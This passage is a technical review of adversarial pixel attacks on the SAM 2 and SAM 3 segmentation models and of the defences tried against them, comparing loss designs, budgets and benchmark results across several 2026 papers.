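*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) presents DistractAttack, a white-box attack that exploits this weakness. A distractor is any area that SAM 2 might mistake for the target. The paper reports that, on ten clean videos, when SAM 2's confidence fell, its candidate masks differed more from one another and its decoder attended more to areas outside the target. Both signals can point to distractors before the tracker fails.

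At each optimisation step, the attacker runs SAM 2 on the clean and attacked versions of the video side by side and looks for three kinds of area:

- areas whose clean features resemble the target more than its surroundings,
- areas covered by candidate masks that SAM 2 considered but did not select, and
- areas outside the target that draw unusually strong decoder attention in the attacked video.

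The attack averages the features in each area and stores up to ten of these averages, merging very similar ones. A distractor that keeps reappearing therefore stays in the collection and gives the attack a consistent direction.

Its objective is the sum of three losses with equal weights. The first is a mask loss that removes the mask from the target. The second is a steering loss that tries to draw the mask over the distractors:

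Σⱼ wⱼ · BCE over Pⱼ (Mᵃ, 1)

Here Mᵃ is the attacked mask and Pⱼ is a distractor's area. The weight wⱼ is larger for areas that resemble the stored distractors, because SAM 2 tracks one object and pulling its mask towards many places at once would work poorly.

The third loss acts on the features. If q is an attacked feature vector, e a stored distractor and p a clean feature vector of the target, it minimises

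−log [Σₑ exp(cos(q, e)/τ) / (Σₑ exp(cos(q, e)/τ) + Σₚ exp(cos(q, p)/τ))]

with τ = 0.07. Take one distractor and one target vector. If q has a similarity of 0.8 to the target and 0.6 to the distractor, the loss is about 2.9. If the two values swap, it falls to about 0.06. The target's features therefore don't have to move far from their original values, as long as they come to resemble the distractor's more.

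### Noise in every frame or only in the first

Gebremedhin and colleagues study two settings. In the video setting, the attacker computes one pattern per video, limited to 8/255, and adds it to every frame. In the one-shot setting, the attacker changes only the prompted frame, by at most 4/255. Both attacks use ten optimisation steps.

The tests use SAM2.1-L, the large version of an improved SAM 2 release. For tracking, the model starts from a correct box in each of 104 sequences, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, from 0 to 1. For segmentation, it starts from a correct mask in each of 100 videos, and the score is the average of mask IoU and outline accuracy, in per cent. Each sequence or video has 100 frames. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

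| Attack | Tracking, every frame | Segmentation, every frame | Tracking, first frame only | Segmentation, first frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.836 | 87.15 | 0.836 | 87.15 |
| Attack-SAM | 0.798 | 76.56 | 0.816 | 61.50 |
| DarkSAM | 0.772 | 72.75 | 0.803 | 57.57 |
| SegPGD | 0.735 | 68.15 | 0.775 | 46.57 |
| UAD | 0.718 | 66.88 | 0.764 | 43.47 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 0.689 | 58.67 | 0.245 | 33.36 |
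| VOSPGD | not tested | not tested | 0.172 | 24.52 |
| DistractAttack | 0.420 | 50.97 | 0.076 | 19.56 |

Corrupting only the first frame can do severe damage, contrary to what *Vanish into Thin Air* suggests. On segmentation, every attack tested in both settings did more damage when it corrupted only the first frame, even though it used half the budget and added noise to just one frame out of 100.

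SAM 2 keeps the first frame in memory permanently, which explains how the damage lasts. This does not explain why noise in every frame does less damage, even though the video setting also corrupts the first frame and has a larger budget. One likely reason is optimisation, since a pattern for 100 frames has to meet many conflicting requirements in ten steps. Increasing the steps to 15 lowered DistractAttack's tracking score from 0.420 to 0.343 in the video setting, but only from 0.076 to 0.071 in the one-shot setting. Another possible reason is that the same noise in every frame may shift the stored and current features in similar ways, so memory attention can still match them. If only the first frame contains noise, SAM 2 has to compare corrupted memories of the target with clean views of it.

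Some of the one-shot results are hard to explain. DarkSAM lowered segmentation scores by almost 30 points but barely affected tracking, even though SAM 2 started with more information in the segmentation test. UAD's tracking score of 0.764 is also hard to reconcile with the reported 31% of target-visible frames in which SAM 2 returned an empty mask. Those frames count as zero overlap, so the average should be below 0.7 unless the target was often absent.

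The attacker doesn't need to see any frames after the first. When DistractAttack searched for distractors in the first frame alone, the one-shot scores were 0.131 for tracking and 22.00% for segmentation, still lower than VOSPGD's. The scores in the table come from searching 20 frames.

### Does steering beat moving the features?

DistractAttack clearly beats UAP-SAM2 and UAD, but it combines steering with a mask loss and its own feature loss, so removing one part at a time better shows what steering contributes. The table shows the segmentation score and the drift rate, which is the percentage of frames with a visible target in which SAM 2 drew a mask that missed the target completely.

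| Version of DistractAttack | Segmentation, every frame | Drift, every frame | Segmentation, first frame only | Drift, first frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask loss only | 68.42 | 2.78 | 47.83 | 0.78 |
| Without mask loss | 62.76 | 9.89 | 34.12 | 11.96 |
| Without steering loss | 58.61 | 6.99 | 37.64 | 3.89 |
| Without feature loss | 56.94 | 7.78 | 30.87 | 4.05 |
| Complete attack | 50.97 | 10.83 | 19.56 | 9.28 |

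Removing the steering loss weakened the attack more than removing the feature loss, by 7.6 versus 6.0 points in the video setting and 18.1 versus 11.3 in the one-shot setting. Without steering, DistractAttack degraded segmentation no more than UAP-SAM2, which left segmentation scores of 58.67% in the video setting and 33.36% in the one-shot setting. Steering therefore seems to help, but the feature loss adds almost as much when the noise is in every frame.

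The feature loss also uses distractors as targets, so this comparison doesn't compare steering with plain displacement. To do that, Gebremedhin and colleagues would have to replace the feature loss with one that only moves the features away from their clean values, and keep everything else the same.

The choice of distractors also affects the attack's results. When the attack searched only for areas with features similar to the target's, segmentation under noise in every frame was 69.47%, slightly worse for the attacker than using the mask loss alone. Giving all distractors equal weight left segmentation at 54.11% but reduced the drift rate from 10.83% to 2.51%, below the 6.99% without any steering loss. This supports the argument that pulling one mask towards several places is counterproductive.

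The tracker also loses the target more often than it follows something else. With noise in every frame, SAM 2 returned an empty mask in 15.77% of the frames where the target was visible, while the drift rate was 10.83%. In the one-shot setting, the figures were 65.73% and 9.28%. The drift rate includes misplaced masks whether or not they landed on a distractor, so SAM 2 may have tracked the wrong object even less often than these rates suggest. Damage was also similar in datasets chosen for their distractors and in more general ones. Steering may therefore work partly by making SAM 2 more likely to lose the target, whether or not it follows another object instead.

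### Other trackers and later corrections

DistractAttack's noise also works on several trackers that modify SAM 2's memory, including DAM4SAM, from *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*. When Gebremedhin and colleagues computed noise on one tracker and used it on another, tracking scores were 0.076 to 0.192 in the one-shot setting and 0.447 to 0.642 with noise in every frame. All these trackers use the SAM2.1-L weights, so the test shows that changing how a tracker manages memory offers limited protection when the encoder stays the same. DAM4SAM, whose memory is designed to handle distractors, resisted the one-shot attack best but still degraded sharply. Existing defences restored only part of the lost tracking quality.

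In a separate test, Gebremedhin and colleagues computed noise on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applied it to videos of up to 1,000 frames. SAM 2.1's tracking score under attack rose by 28.7% for DistractAttack and by 46.1% for UAP-SAM2, so both attacks weakened, but DistractAttack weakened less.

Neither attack has been tested with a user who corrects the tracker during the video. Zhou and colleagues found that giving SAM 2 more prompt points slightly reduced the damage in their examples, and Gebremedhin and colleagues prompted it only in the first frame. Ravi and colleagues report that one click in a later frame can recover a lost object in ordinary video. After a one-shot attack, such a click would fall on a clean frame and add an uncorrupted memory to the memory bank. An automated system that no one monitors would not receive these corrections.

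## SAM 3: features, concept scores and two conflicting comparisons

SAM 3 has a detector, which SAM 2 lacks, that searches each new frame for whatever the user has named. This lets SAM 3 correct some tracking errors without the user's help. It also gives attackers a new target, the scores used to determine whether the named thing is in the picture. Two papers from August and September 2026 describe attacks on these scores, but their results conflict sharply on which older attacks still work on SAM 3.

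### From a phrase to a set of masks

SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) is designed to find every instance of a concept in an image. Given a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", it returns a separate mask for each striped cat. Users can also draw a box around one example, and SAM 3 then looks for similar objects.

As in earlier versions, the image encoder processes the picture once, without the prompt. A separate text encoder turns the phrase into vectors, and six layers of attention mix these into the image features. A decoder then uses 200 learned vectors, called object queries, to read the mixed features. Each query produces one candidate object with a box, a mask and a score.

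Pixel noise can't change the text vectors, but it can change the image features they mix with. The detector and the tracker share one encoder, so displaced features affect both. Noise can also corrupt an example box prompt itself, as it can a click in SEEM, because SAM 3 encodes the box partly by pooling the image features inside it.

Deciding whether a picture contains a cat often requires looking at the whole scene, while outlining the cat requires local detail. Carion and colleagues therefore split the two tasks. They added a presence token, a vector from which SAM 3 estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the picture. If ℓᵢ is the logit of candidate i and p is the presence logit, the candidate's final score is

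sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a logit into a probability. In the usual tests, SAM 3 keeps a candidate only if this score is above 0.5. A candidate with a probability of 0.90 passes if the presence probability is 0.95, because 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If presence falls to 0.50, the score is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and SAM 3 discards the candidate, however good its mask.

All 200 candidates share the same presence probability. If it drops below 0.5, none of them can pass, because no candidate's own probability exceeds 1. In the example, the attacker can remove every striped cat by lowering the presence logit from about 2.9 to 0. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that a low presence score can also block every detection without an attack, even though part of SAM 3 responds to the phrase, as with "transparent object".

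The presence probability has no effect when a user clicks on or boxes a single object in a still image. SAM 3 sets it to 1 in this case because the object is known to be there.

### Scoring masks and scoring presence

The August paper reports average precision (AP) and a newer score called cgF1. To compute AP, an evaluator ranks the predicted masks by score and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of masks so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. The COCO version used here also averages over ten IoU thresholds for a match, from 0.50 to 0.95.

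AP depends on the order of the scores, so a model can do well even if its probabilities are misleading. Carion and colleagues therefore proposed cgF1, which counts only masks with a score above 0.5:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

The first factor, pmF1, measures how well the masks match real objects in images that contain the named thing. IL_MCC, a correlation ranging from −1 to 1, measures how reliably SAM 3 returns a mask when the thing is present and nothing when it is absent. On SA-Co/Gold, a test set released with SAM 3, the model scores about 0.66 on pmF1 and 0.82 on IL_MCC, for a cgF1 of 54.1.

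In SA-Co/Gold, 84.4% of the phrases name something that isn't in the image. A model that never returned a mask would answer all of those correctly, but its IL_MCC would be 0 by convention, and its cgF1 would be 0 too. An attack that makes SAM 3 miss every object therefore counts as fully successful when measured by cgF1.

### Universal Concept Disruption

Wang and colleagues call their attack Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) and give it a budget of 8/255. They computed its fixed pattern from 100 images, half from LVIS and half from SA-Co/Silver, another collection released with SAM 3. Each image came with up to four phrases naming something in it. They made two updates per image in a single pass, about 200 in total.

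The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses on SAM 3's output, minus a term that rewards changes to its features:

0.5 · L_score + 0.15 · L_area + 0.5 · L_Dice − D_feat

The score loss averages the ten highest final scores, counting only the amount by which each exceeds a set margin. The loss uses the product σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p), so the attacker can reduce it by lowering either probability.

The other two output losses apply to the masks that remain. The area loss is the average share of the picture covered by the three highest-scoring masks, so minimizing it shrinks them. The Dice loss compares each of these masks with the three best masks from the clean picture and takes the highest overlap. Minimizing this overlap pushes the masks away from all the objects SAM 3 originally found, which stops a mask from moving from one cat to another.

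The feature term is the squared displacement of the encoder's last feature map F, relative to its original size:

D_feat = ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖² / ‖F(x)‖²

up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is Croce and Hein's objective with a normalisation, so pictures with large feature values don't dominate the average.

The weights give the feature term a lot of influence. Scores, areas and Dice overlaps can't exceed 1, so the three output losses contribute at most 1.15 in total. If the attacked features kept their length but became perpendicular to the clean ones, D_feat alone would be 2. The area loss has little effect for small objects. Completely removing a mask that covers a tenth of the image gains the attacker only 0.015.

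### A feature attack comes close

Wang and colleagues adapted six earlier attacks to produce universal noise for SAM 3 and gave each the same budget, training data and schedule. CPA is a cross-prompt attack by Long and colleagues. GRAT, Xia and colleagues' attack on fine-tuned models, targets only the encoder's features. The table shows mask AP averaged over five datasets, with text prompts and 100 test images per dataset. It also shows cgF1 averaged over the two datasets that also include prompts for absent objects. Lower scores mean stronger attacks.

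| Attack | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 50.24 |
| S-RA | 58.46 | 47.32 |
| UAPGD | 57.75 | 46.00 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 46.20 |
| CPA | 47.54 | 28.44 |
| GRAT | 21.76 | 22.24 |
| UCD | 18.73 | 20.49 |

UCD is the strongest attack on every dataset, but GRAT achieves 93% of UCD's reduction in AP without using the presence score, the masks or any phrase. UCD's lead over GRAT ranges from 0.6 points on PhraseCut to 5.4 on RefCOCO. Wang and colleagues repeated the sampling of test images three times but report no spread, so it is unclear whether the smaller gaps are meaningful.

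The ablation also points to features. Removing the feature term weakened UCD more than removing any other loss, although every loss helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that feature disruption makes the noise transfer, while the output losses direct it at the final masks. Their other tests show how much the details of the output losses matter:

| Version of UCD | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack, four phrases per image | 18.73 | 20.49 |
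| Lowers candidates' own scores only | 37.45 | 32.33 |
| Lowers presence only | 57.34 | 45.03 |
| Three phrases per image | 24.91 | 29.72 |
| Two phrases per image | 37.15 | 31.16 |
| One phrase per image | 46.00 | 39.43 |
| Four phrases, shuffled between images | 27.71 | 30.21 |
| 8×8 grid of clicks instead of phrases | 26.42 | 29.39 |

The presence-only version hardly worked, which is surprising for an attack built around the presence score. A presence probability below 0.5 would have removed every mask, so the noise must have failed to push it that low on most test images. Saturation may explain why. The derivative of σ(p) is σ(p)(1 − σ(p)), which is less than 0.01 when the presence probability is 99%. If the presence-only loss used this probability, it would have had almost no gradient on the images where the probability was highest. The product also lets the attacker lower the score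 through candidates whose own probabilities are less extreme.

The number of phrases per image also had a large effect, even though the feature term doesn't depend on the phrases. With one phrase, AP was still 46.00 after UCD's attack, more than twice the AP after GRAT's, which targets features alone. A large reward for moving the features therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack in 200 updates. GRAT's random combination of features from different layers may find more damaging directions than UCD's plain distance, but Wang and colleagues did not test GRAT's feature loss inside UCD.

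When the phrases were shuffled, most images were paired with a phrase for something they did not contain, but the attack still reduced AP to 27.71. The feature term probably explains much of this, since it stays correct whatever phrase accompanies the image.

### SAM 3.1 and later video frames

Wang and colleagues then tested the same pattern on SAM 3.1 without further optimisation. Average mask AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66 and cgF1 from 51.72 to 20.24. SAM 3.1 kept 30% of its clean AP, compared with 32% for SAM 3, so the pattern was no less effective on SAM 3.1. This is little evidence about transfer to unrelated models, because SAM 3.1 keeps SAM 3's design for handling phrases and presence.

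Adding the pattern to only the first 1, 7 or 14 frames of 15-frame video clips lowered AP on the remaining clean frames by 4.0, 5.3 and 10.4 points respectively. Since those frames were clean, the drop must come from what the tracker stored earlier.

This is far less damage than DistractAttack does to SAM 2 by corrupting only the prompted frame. Some of the difference must come from the attacks, because DistractAttack computes separate noise for each video and targets the tracker. SAM 3's detector probably helps as well. It searches every clean frame again for objects that match the phrase, starts tracking those the tracker missed and replaces tracked masks that no longer match its own. By default, it also refreshes the tracker every 16 frames if both have high confidence scores. A 15-frame clip is too short to show the effect of these refreshes.

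### AdvPCS searches for the hardest prompts

*Universal Concept Disruption* uses phrases that people have already attached to the training images. AdvPCS, the attack in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, searches for the prompts that are hardest to defeat and optimises against them.

For text, a large language model rewrites the phrase in several ways. For clicks, the attack tries points on the left, centre and right of the object. For boxes, it tries one that fits the object and the same box enlarged by 15% and 30%. The attack picks the prompt from each group that makes SAM 3's detector most confident, then computes the noise against all three together.

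This differs from S-RA, in which Shen and colleagues average over many click prompts. Suppose an attack leaves three phrases for the same object with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The average is 0.47, just below the threshold, but a user who types the third phrase still gets the mask. AdvPCS is designed to bring all three scores below the threshold by concentrating on the third phrase.

AdvPCS pushes both the presence logit and the candidates' own logits towards τ = ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. With r for the presence logit, z for a candidate's logit, and t, c and b for text, click and box prompts, the losses are

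(r_t − τ)² + (r_c − τ)² + (r_b − τ)²

(z_t − τ)² + (z_c − τ)² + 5(z_b − τ)²

The second loss gives boxes five times the weight because they were harder to attack. If both probabilities are 1%, the final score is 0.0001. Another term penalises differences between the candidates' probabilities under the three prompt types, so that the noise is not effective against only one of them.

Using logits avoids the saturation problem. At a presence probability of 99%, r is about 4.6, so the derivative of (r − τ)² is about 18. The gradient is therefore largest when the presence probability is highest. This might explain why lowering presence works well in AdvPCS but hardly at all in the presence-only version of UCD.

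For video, AdvPCS adds the memory loss described in the previous section. It has no other term that moves features away from their clean values, so it changes the encoder's output only as far as that helps lower the detector's scores or disrupt the memories.

The pattern has a budget of 10/255. The attack computes it from SA-Co frames, and for the image tests it uses 1,500 of them and makes 15 passes. The table shows mIoU on SAM 3 in per cent. Each average covers seven tests, one with text prompts on SA-Co, and one with clicks and one with boxes on each of YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS.

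| Attack | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.65 | 77.74 |
| DarkSAM | 74.30 | 73.67 |
| Attack-SAM | 70.24 | 72.90 |
| UAD | 27.15 | 32.31 |
| S-RA | 23.01 | 40.02 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 11.58 | 29.83 |
| AdvPCS | 2.49 | 18.33 |

With text prompts on SA-Co, AdvPCS reduced SAM 3's mIoU to 0.07% on images and 0.00% on video. EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate SAM 3, did somewhat better, at 11.19% and 12.50%. Removing any one of the three detector losses, the memory loss or the prompt search weakened the attack. The paper does not say whether the SA-Co test videos were separate from the training videos, so the text results may slightly overstate the attack's strength. The click and box results don't have this problem, since they come from other datasets.

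### Do informative prompts protect against feature attacks?

According to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, feature-space attacks become less effective when prompts contain more information. UAD, which pulls the embedding towards that of a deformed image, fits this pattern. On images, mIoU under UAD was about 7% to 14% with clicks or text, but 47% to 49% with boxes. A box may partly compensate for damaged features, as suggested earlier for the first SAM.

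But boxes also protect SAM 3 against AdvPCS. On video, AdvPCS left an mIoU of 6% to 8% with clicks and 25% to 41% with boxes, even though it gives boxes extra weight. More clicks also helped SAM 3 resist the attack. Averaged over the three click datasets, the score under attack rose from 7.45% with one click to 19.71% with five, while the clean score rose only from 74.71% to 83.35%. Informative prompts therefore seem to make attacks harder in general. They may weaken UAD more than most attacks, but UAD is the only one in the comparison that targets only features.

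The same paper argues that attackers should target the detector's confidence, because mIoU and confidence fell together under UAP-SAM2, UAD and S-RA. But a correlation across three attacks can't show that either causes the other, since corrupted features could lower confidence and degrade the masks independently. GRAT would have been a more demanding test of feature attacks, but the AdvPCS comparison omits it.

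### The defences each paper tried

Wang and colleagues first tried a defence that prompts for the same object in four ways, such as "dog", "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog", and keeps masks with a high average score. The defence cut AP on clean images from 59.43 to 16.55, and the attack cut it further to 2.03. The attack caused a smaller absolute drop than it did without the defence, but only because AP was already low. It removed 88% of the remaining AP, compared with 68% for the undefended model.

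They also retrained SAM 3's detector and presence layers on a mixture of clean and attacked images, leaving both encoders unchanged. AP on clean images rose slightly to 60.62, but the original noise still reduced AP to 20.84. This is consistent with UCD's feature term being important, since the retrained layers still receive the same displaced features.

A noise pattern recomputed against the retrained model was weaker than the old one, leaving an AP of 32.28. This suggests that UCD's short optimisation doesn't reliably find the strongest pattern available. The higher score doesn't show that retraining helped, because an attacker could reuse the old pattern. The AP scores under the two patterns differ by more than 11 points on this model, nearly four times UCD's average lead over GRAT.

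On video, a filter that rejected tracks with unstable scores or masks reduced the drop in AP to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. But under attack, SAM 3 had a lower AP with the filter than without it. After an attack on the first frame, for example, AP was 28.90 with the filter and 43.45 without it.

The AdvPCS experiments tested two image corruptions, simulated spatters on the lens and altered colour saturation. At the highest severity, these lowered clean mIoU from about 70% to 40%, while mIoU under attack stayed below 15%. Pruning the model was no better, as removing 60% of its weights reduced clean mIoU to below 5%. Neither corruption is meant to remove adversarial noise, so these tests provide little evidence about defences such as compression or cropping.

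Neither paper tests using a separate model to decide whether a concept is present in the image. Carion and colleagues replaced SAM 3's presence score with one from a fine-tuned language model that also takes images as input, which raised cgF1 on clean images from 54.0 to 61.2. Noise computed for SAM 3's encoder might affect that second model less. If so, using it would counter an attack on the presence score, but the masks would still come from SAM 3's corrupted features.

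### Why the comparisons disagree

Each paper finds DarkSAM weak and its own attack strongest. Their results differ most on S-RA and on UAP-SAM2, the attack on SAM 2 by Zhou and colleagues. For easier comparison, the last three rows show the share of the clean score that remains under each attack.

| | UCD paper | AdvPCS paper, image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training data | 100 photographs | 1,500 video frames |
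| Passes over the data | 1, with two updates per image | 15 |
| Approximate number of updates | 200 | 22,500 |
| Test prompts | Text | Text, clicks and boxes |
| Metric | Mask AP | mIoU |
| Left by UAP-SAM2 | 96% | 14% |
| Left by S-RA | 98% | 28% |
| Left by DarkSAM | 100% | 91% |

The difference between the metrics can't explain a gap this large. AP penalizes missed objects and false detections more than mIoU does, and it increases with outline accuracy. So an attack that cuts average overlap to a seventh of its clean value would not leave AP almost unchanged on the same masks.

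The type of test prompt may be a better explanation, but it can't explain the conflict alone. Zhou's and Shen's teams designed their attacks for clicks and boxes, whereas Wang's team tests only text. Yet in the AdvPCS tests, UAP-SAM2 reduced mIoU to 1.18% with text prompts on SA-Co video. The version of UCD trained on a grid of clicks also shows that noise computed with clicks can work against text prompts.

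Training length is the most likely cause. If AdvPCS makes one update per frame, as its batch size of one implies, each attack in the AdvPCS paper gets more than a hundred times as many updates as in the UCD paper. The AdvPCS attack improved quickly at first and levelled off only after about 15 passes, but even its first pass would have over seven times as many updates as UCD's whole run. A short schedule may favour feature attacks such as GRAT, because every position in every image contributes to a feature loss, while score and mask losses depend mainly on a few candidates or areas. If so, the weak baseline results in the UCD paper reflect how quickly the attacks improve rather than how strong they become with longer training.

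The budget could add to this effect. UCD reduced AP to 56.73 at 4/255, 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255, so most of its damage appears between 4/255 and 8/255. If the same sharp drop comes at a slightly larger budget for UAP-SAM2 and S-RA, moving from 8/255 to 10/255 could make a large difference. But AdvPCS was already strong at 4/255, which again suggests that longer training matters more than the extra 2/255.

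AdvPCS trains and tests on video frames, many of which resemble one another, while UCD uses separate photographs from more varied collections. A pattern may be easier to find for the video frames, but neither paper tests this.

Wang and colleagues' code could also be wrong if they copied the sign errors in UAP-SAM2's printed formulas. The AdvPCS team includes several of UAP-SAM2's developers, who would know what the original code does. There is no evidence that Wang and colleagues made this mistake, and it would not explain S-RA's weak result. Familiarity with the original code also does not guarantee a strong baseline, since some of the same researchers developed DarkSAM, which did poorly in both papers.

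The teams could narrow down the cause with little effort by exchanging patterns, since a universal perturbation is a single image-sized file and both teams resize their pictures to 1,008×1,008 pixels. Wang and colleagues could scale the other team's UAP-SAM2 and S-RA patterns down to 8/255 and add them to their own test photographs. If AP collapsed, the difference would come from how the teams computed the noise. If it stayed near 59, the budget, the test pictures or the prompts would be more likely causes.

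If the difference does come from the computation, the next step would be to train UAP-SAM2, S-RA, GRAT, UCD and AdvPCS from the same codebase at 8/255, saving each pattern after 200, 1,500 and 22,500 updates. Testing every saved pattern with text, click and box prompts would show whether GRAT keeps its lead once the other attacks have had time to converge.

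## Robust SAM and feature smoothing: defending the encoder

When Wang and colleagues retrained SAM 3's detector on attacked images, the encoder kept sending it the same displaced features, and the original noise still worked. A defence can instead try to keep the encoder's output stable. Long and colleagues adjust 512 parameters in the last layers of SAM's encoder. Feature-Space Smoothing averages an encoder's features over noisy copies of the image, which gives a mathematical guarantee about the features, but its developers have not tested it on segmentation.

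### Attacking the channels that clicks and boxes share

Long and colleagues began with a stronger attack, which they then used to train and test their defence. Their cross-prompt attack, CPA, first looks for the features that matter most to the masks. SAM's embedding has 256 channels, each a 64×64 map, and CPA switches them off one at a time:

1. Run the encoder once, then run the decoder with a click and with a box to get two clean masks.
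2. Set one channel to zero, leave the other 255 alone, and measure how much each mask changes. Repeat this for every channel.
3. List the five channels that matter most for the click and the five that matter most for the box. Keep the channels that appear on both lists.
4. Compute pixel noise that pushes the kept channels towards the negative of their original values.

If C is the set of kept channels and fᵢ(x) is the map for channel i, the last step solves

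minimise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x + δ) + fᵢ(x)‖², with i in C and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The printed update rule probably has a sign error, because it moves the pixels in the direction that raises this loss. CPA is a feature-targeted pixel attack, but it uses the decoder and two prompts to choose its target. The search needs 512 extra runs of the small decoder but none of the encoder.

CPA relies on clicks and boxes depending on the same few channels, since two random lists of five channels would share a channel only about one time in ten. Zeroing channels is a rough way to find the ones that matter. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. A channel with nearly the same large value everywhere may look important because the decoder depends on that value, even though it contains little information about the picture. Replacing each channel with its average instead of zero would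 help tell these cases apart.

### A large budget and a favourable test

The table shows the success rates, in per cent, that Long and colleagues measured with 20 steps. They count an attack as successful only if the IoU is below 0.5 for both the click and the box. VOC is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Model | Noise computed for | SA-1B, 4/255 | SA-1B, 8/255 | SA-1B, 16/255 | VOC, 8/255 | VOC, 16/255 |
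|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | A click | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SAM | A box | 14.2 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 19.1 | 44.4 |
| SAM | Shared channels (CPA) | 20.4 | 36.2 | 75.6 | 30.3 | 62.9 |
| SAM 2 | A click | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| SAM 2 | A box | 7.5 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 20.0 |
| SAM 2 | Shared channels (CPA) | 12.0 | 19.1 | 36.9 | 18.7 | 34.4 |

CPA has the highest success rate in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the budget. On SAM with SA-1B images, it beats the box attack by 31 points at 16/255 and by less than three at 8/255, the budget most other papers use.

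The rule also favors CPA, because each of the other two attacks is optimized for only one type of prompt and the rule tests both. A mask-targeted attack that averages its loss over a click and a box would be a fairer comparison, but Long and colleagues did not run one. They also left out Croce and Hein's attack, so their results don't show whether changing a few selected channels works better than changing all 256.

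A single click is often ambiguous, so an attack can also count as successful when it changes the mask to another acceptable one. The box requirement limits this problem.

CPA ranks in the middle in later comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on SAM 3, and CPA was the third strongest, far behind GRAT. On SAM 2.1-L, Gebremedhin and colleagues found that CPA reduced the video segmentation score to 70.17% with noise in every frame and 52.46% with noise in only the first. It did more damage than Attack-SAM and DarkSAM but less than UAD.

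### Retraining 512 numbers

The defence changes only the convolutions at the end of SAM's encoder, which turn the transformer's output into the 256-channel embedding. A convolution of this kind multiplies feature vectors by a matrix of weights, W. Singular value decomposition rewrites that matrix as

W = U P Vᵀ = Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in the input, each uᵢ is a direction in the output, and the singular value pᵢ is the factor by which the layer stretches the input's component along vᵢ. Long and colleagues freeze the directions and train only the singular values. SAM's encoder ends with two convolutions, each with 256 output channels, which would account for the total of 512.

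The 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves vectors along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If an attack mostly adds noise along (1, 1), and training lowers the first singular value from 3 to 1.5 to counter it, the matrix's rows become (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25).

| Input to the layer | Output before | Output after |
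|---|---|---|
| Noise (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Clean features (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Clean features (3, 1) | (7, 5) | (4, 2) |

The layer now halves the noise, and the first set of clean features passes through unharmed. The second set loses information because part of it lies along the same direction as the noise. Training can strengthen or weaken each direction but cannot pick new ones, so the defence works only to the extent that the existing directions separate noise from useful features. The defence also can't repair anything inside the transformer, whose weights stay the same.

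Long and colleagues trained the model for 500 passes over attacked VOC images, rewarding positive scores for the pixels of the annotated object. Adapting 512 numbers was about three and a half times as fast as adapting all 93.7 million parameters of SAM's smallest version.

### Robust scores and clean scores

Long and colleagues report in their abstract that mIoU under attack improves by at least 15%. Their detailed results are better, with gains of 20 to 30 percentage points on all four datasets and against all three attacks. The next table gives mIoU with the annotated masks. SAM-LoRA adapts the encoder with 144,000 trainable parameters.

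| Dataset and attack | Original SAM | SAM-LoRA | Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, click attack | 29.5 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| VOC, box attack | 16.9 | 32.8 | 39.5 |
| VOC, CPA | 6.4 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| SA-1B, click attack | 23.7 | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| SA-1B, box attack | 17.2 | 44.3 | 41.5 |
| SA-1B, CPA | 8.1 | 31.9 | 36.0 |

On COCO and DAVIS, which were not used for training, Robust SAM scored 29.6% and 37.9% under CPA, compared with 5.9% and 7.5% for the original SAM. Training more parameters did not always protect the model better. Adapting almost the whole model, including both encoder and decoder, gave a score of only 8.7% on VOC under CPA, which Long and colleagues attribute to severe overfitting.

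Robust SAM does worse on clean images when the user draws a box, especially on SA-1B, the kind of picture SAM knows best:

| Clean images | Original SAM, click | Robust SAM, click | Original SAM, box | Robust SAM, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 | 71.3 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO | 38.1 | 54.8 | 78.8 | 64.2 |
| SA-1B | 32.0 | 28.7 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

A loss of 20 points for boxes on SA-1B is a high price for a general-purpose tool, though SAM-LoRA lost 36.

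With clicks, however, Robust SAM beat the original by about 17 points on clean VOC and COCO images. This is probably because training on VOC taught the model which objects the annotators had in mind, so a click on a dog's ear now returns the whole dog. Resistance to noise can't explain the gain, because these images contain none. The same training effect would also raise scores on attacked images, so some of the apparent robustness may be ordinary adaptation to the dataset. Training the same 512 numbers on clean VOC images and then testing on attacked ones would show how much.

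It is also hard to tell how close the defended model comes to full recovery. Long and colleagues report separate scores for click and box prompts on clean images, but on attacked images they report only one score per attack and don't specify the prompt.

### Did the attacker know about the defence?

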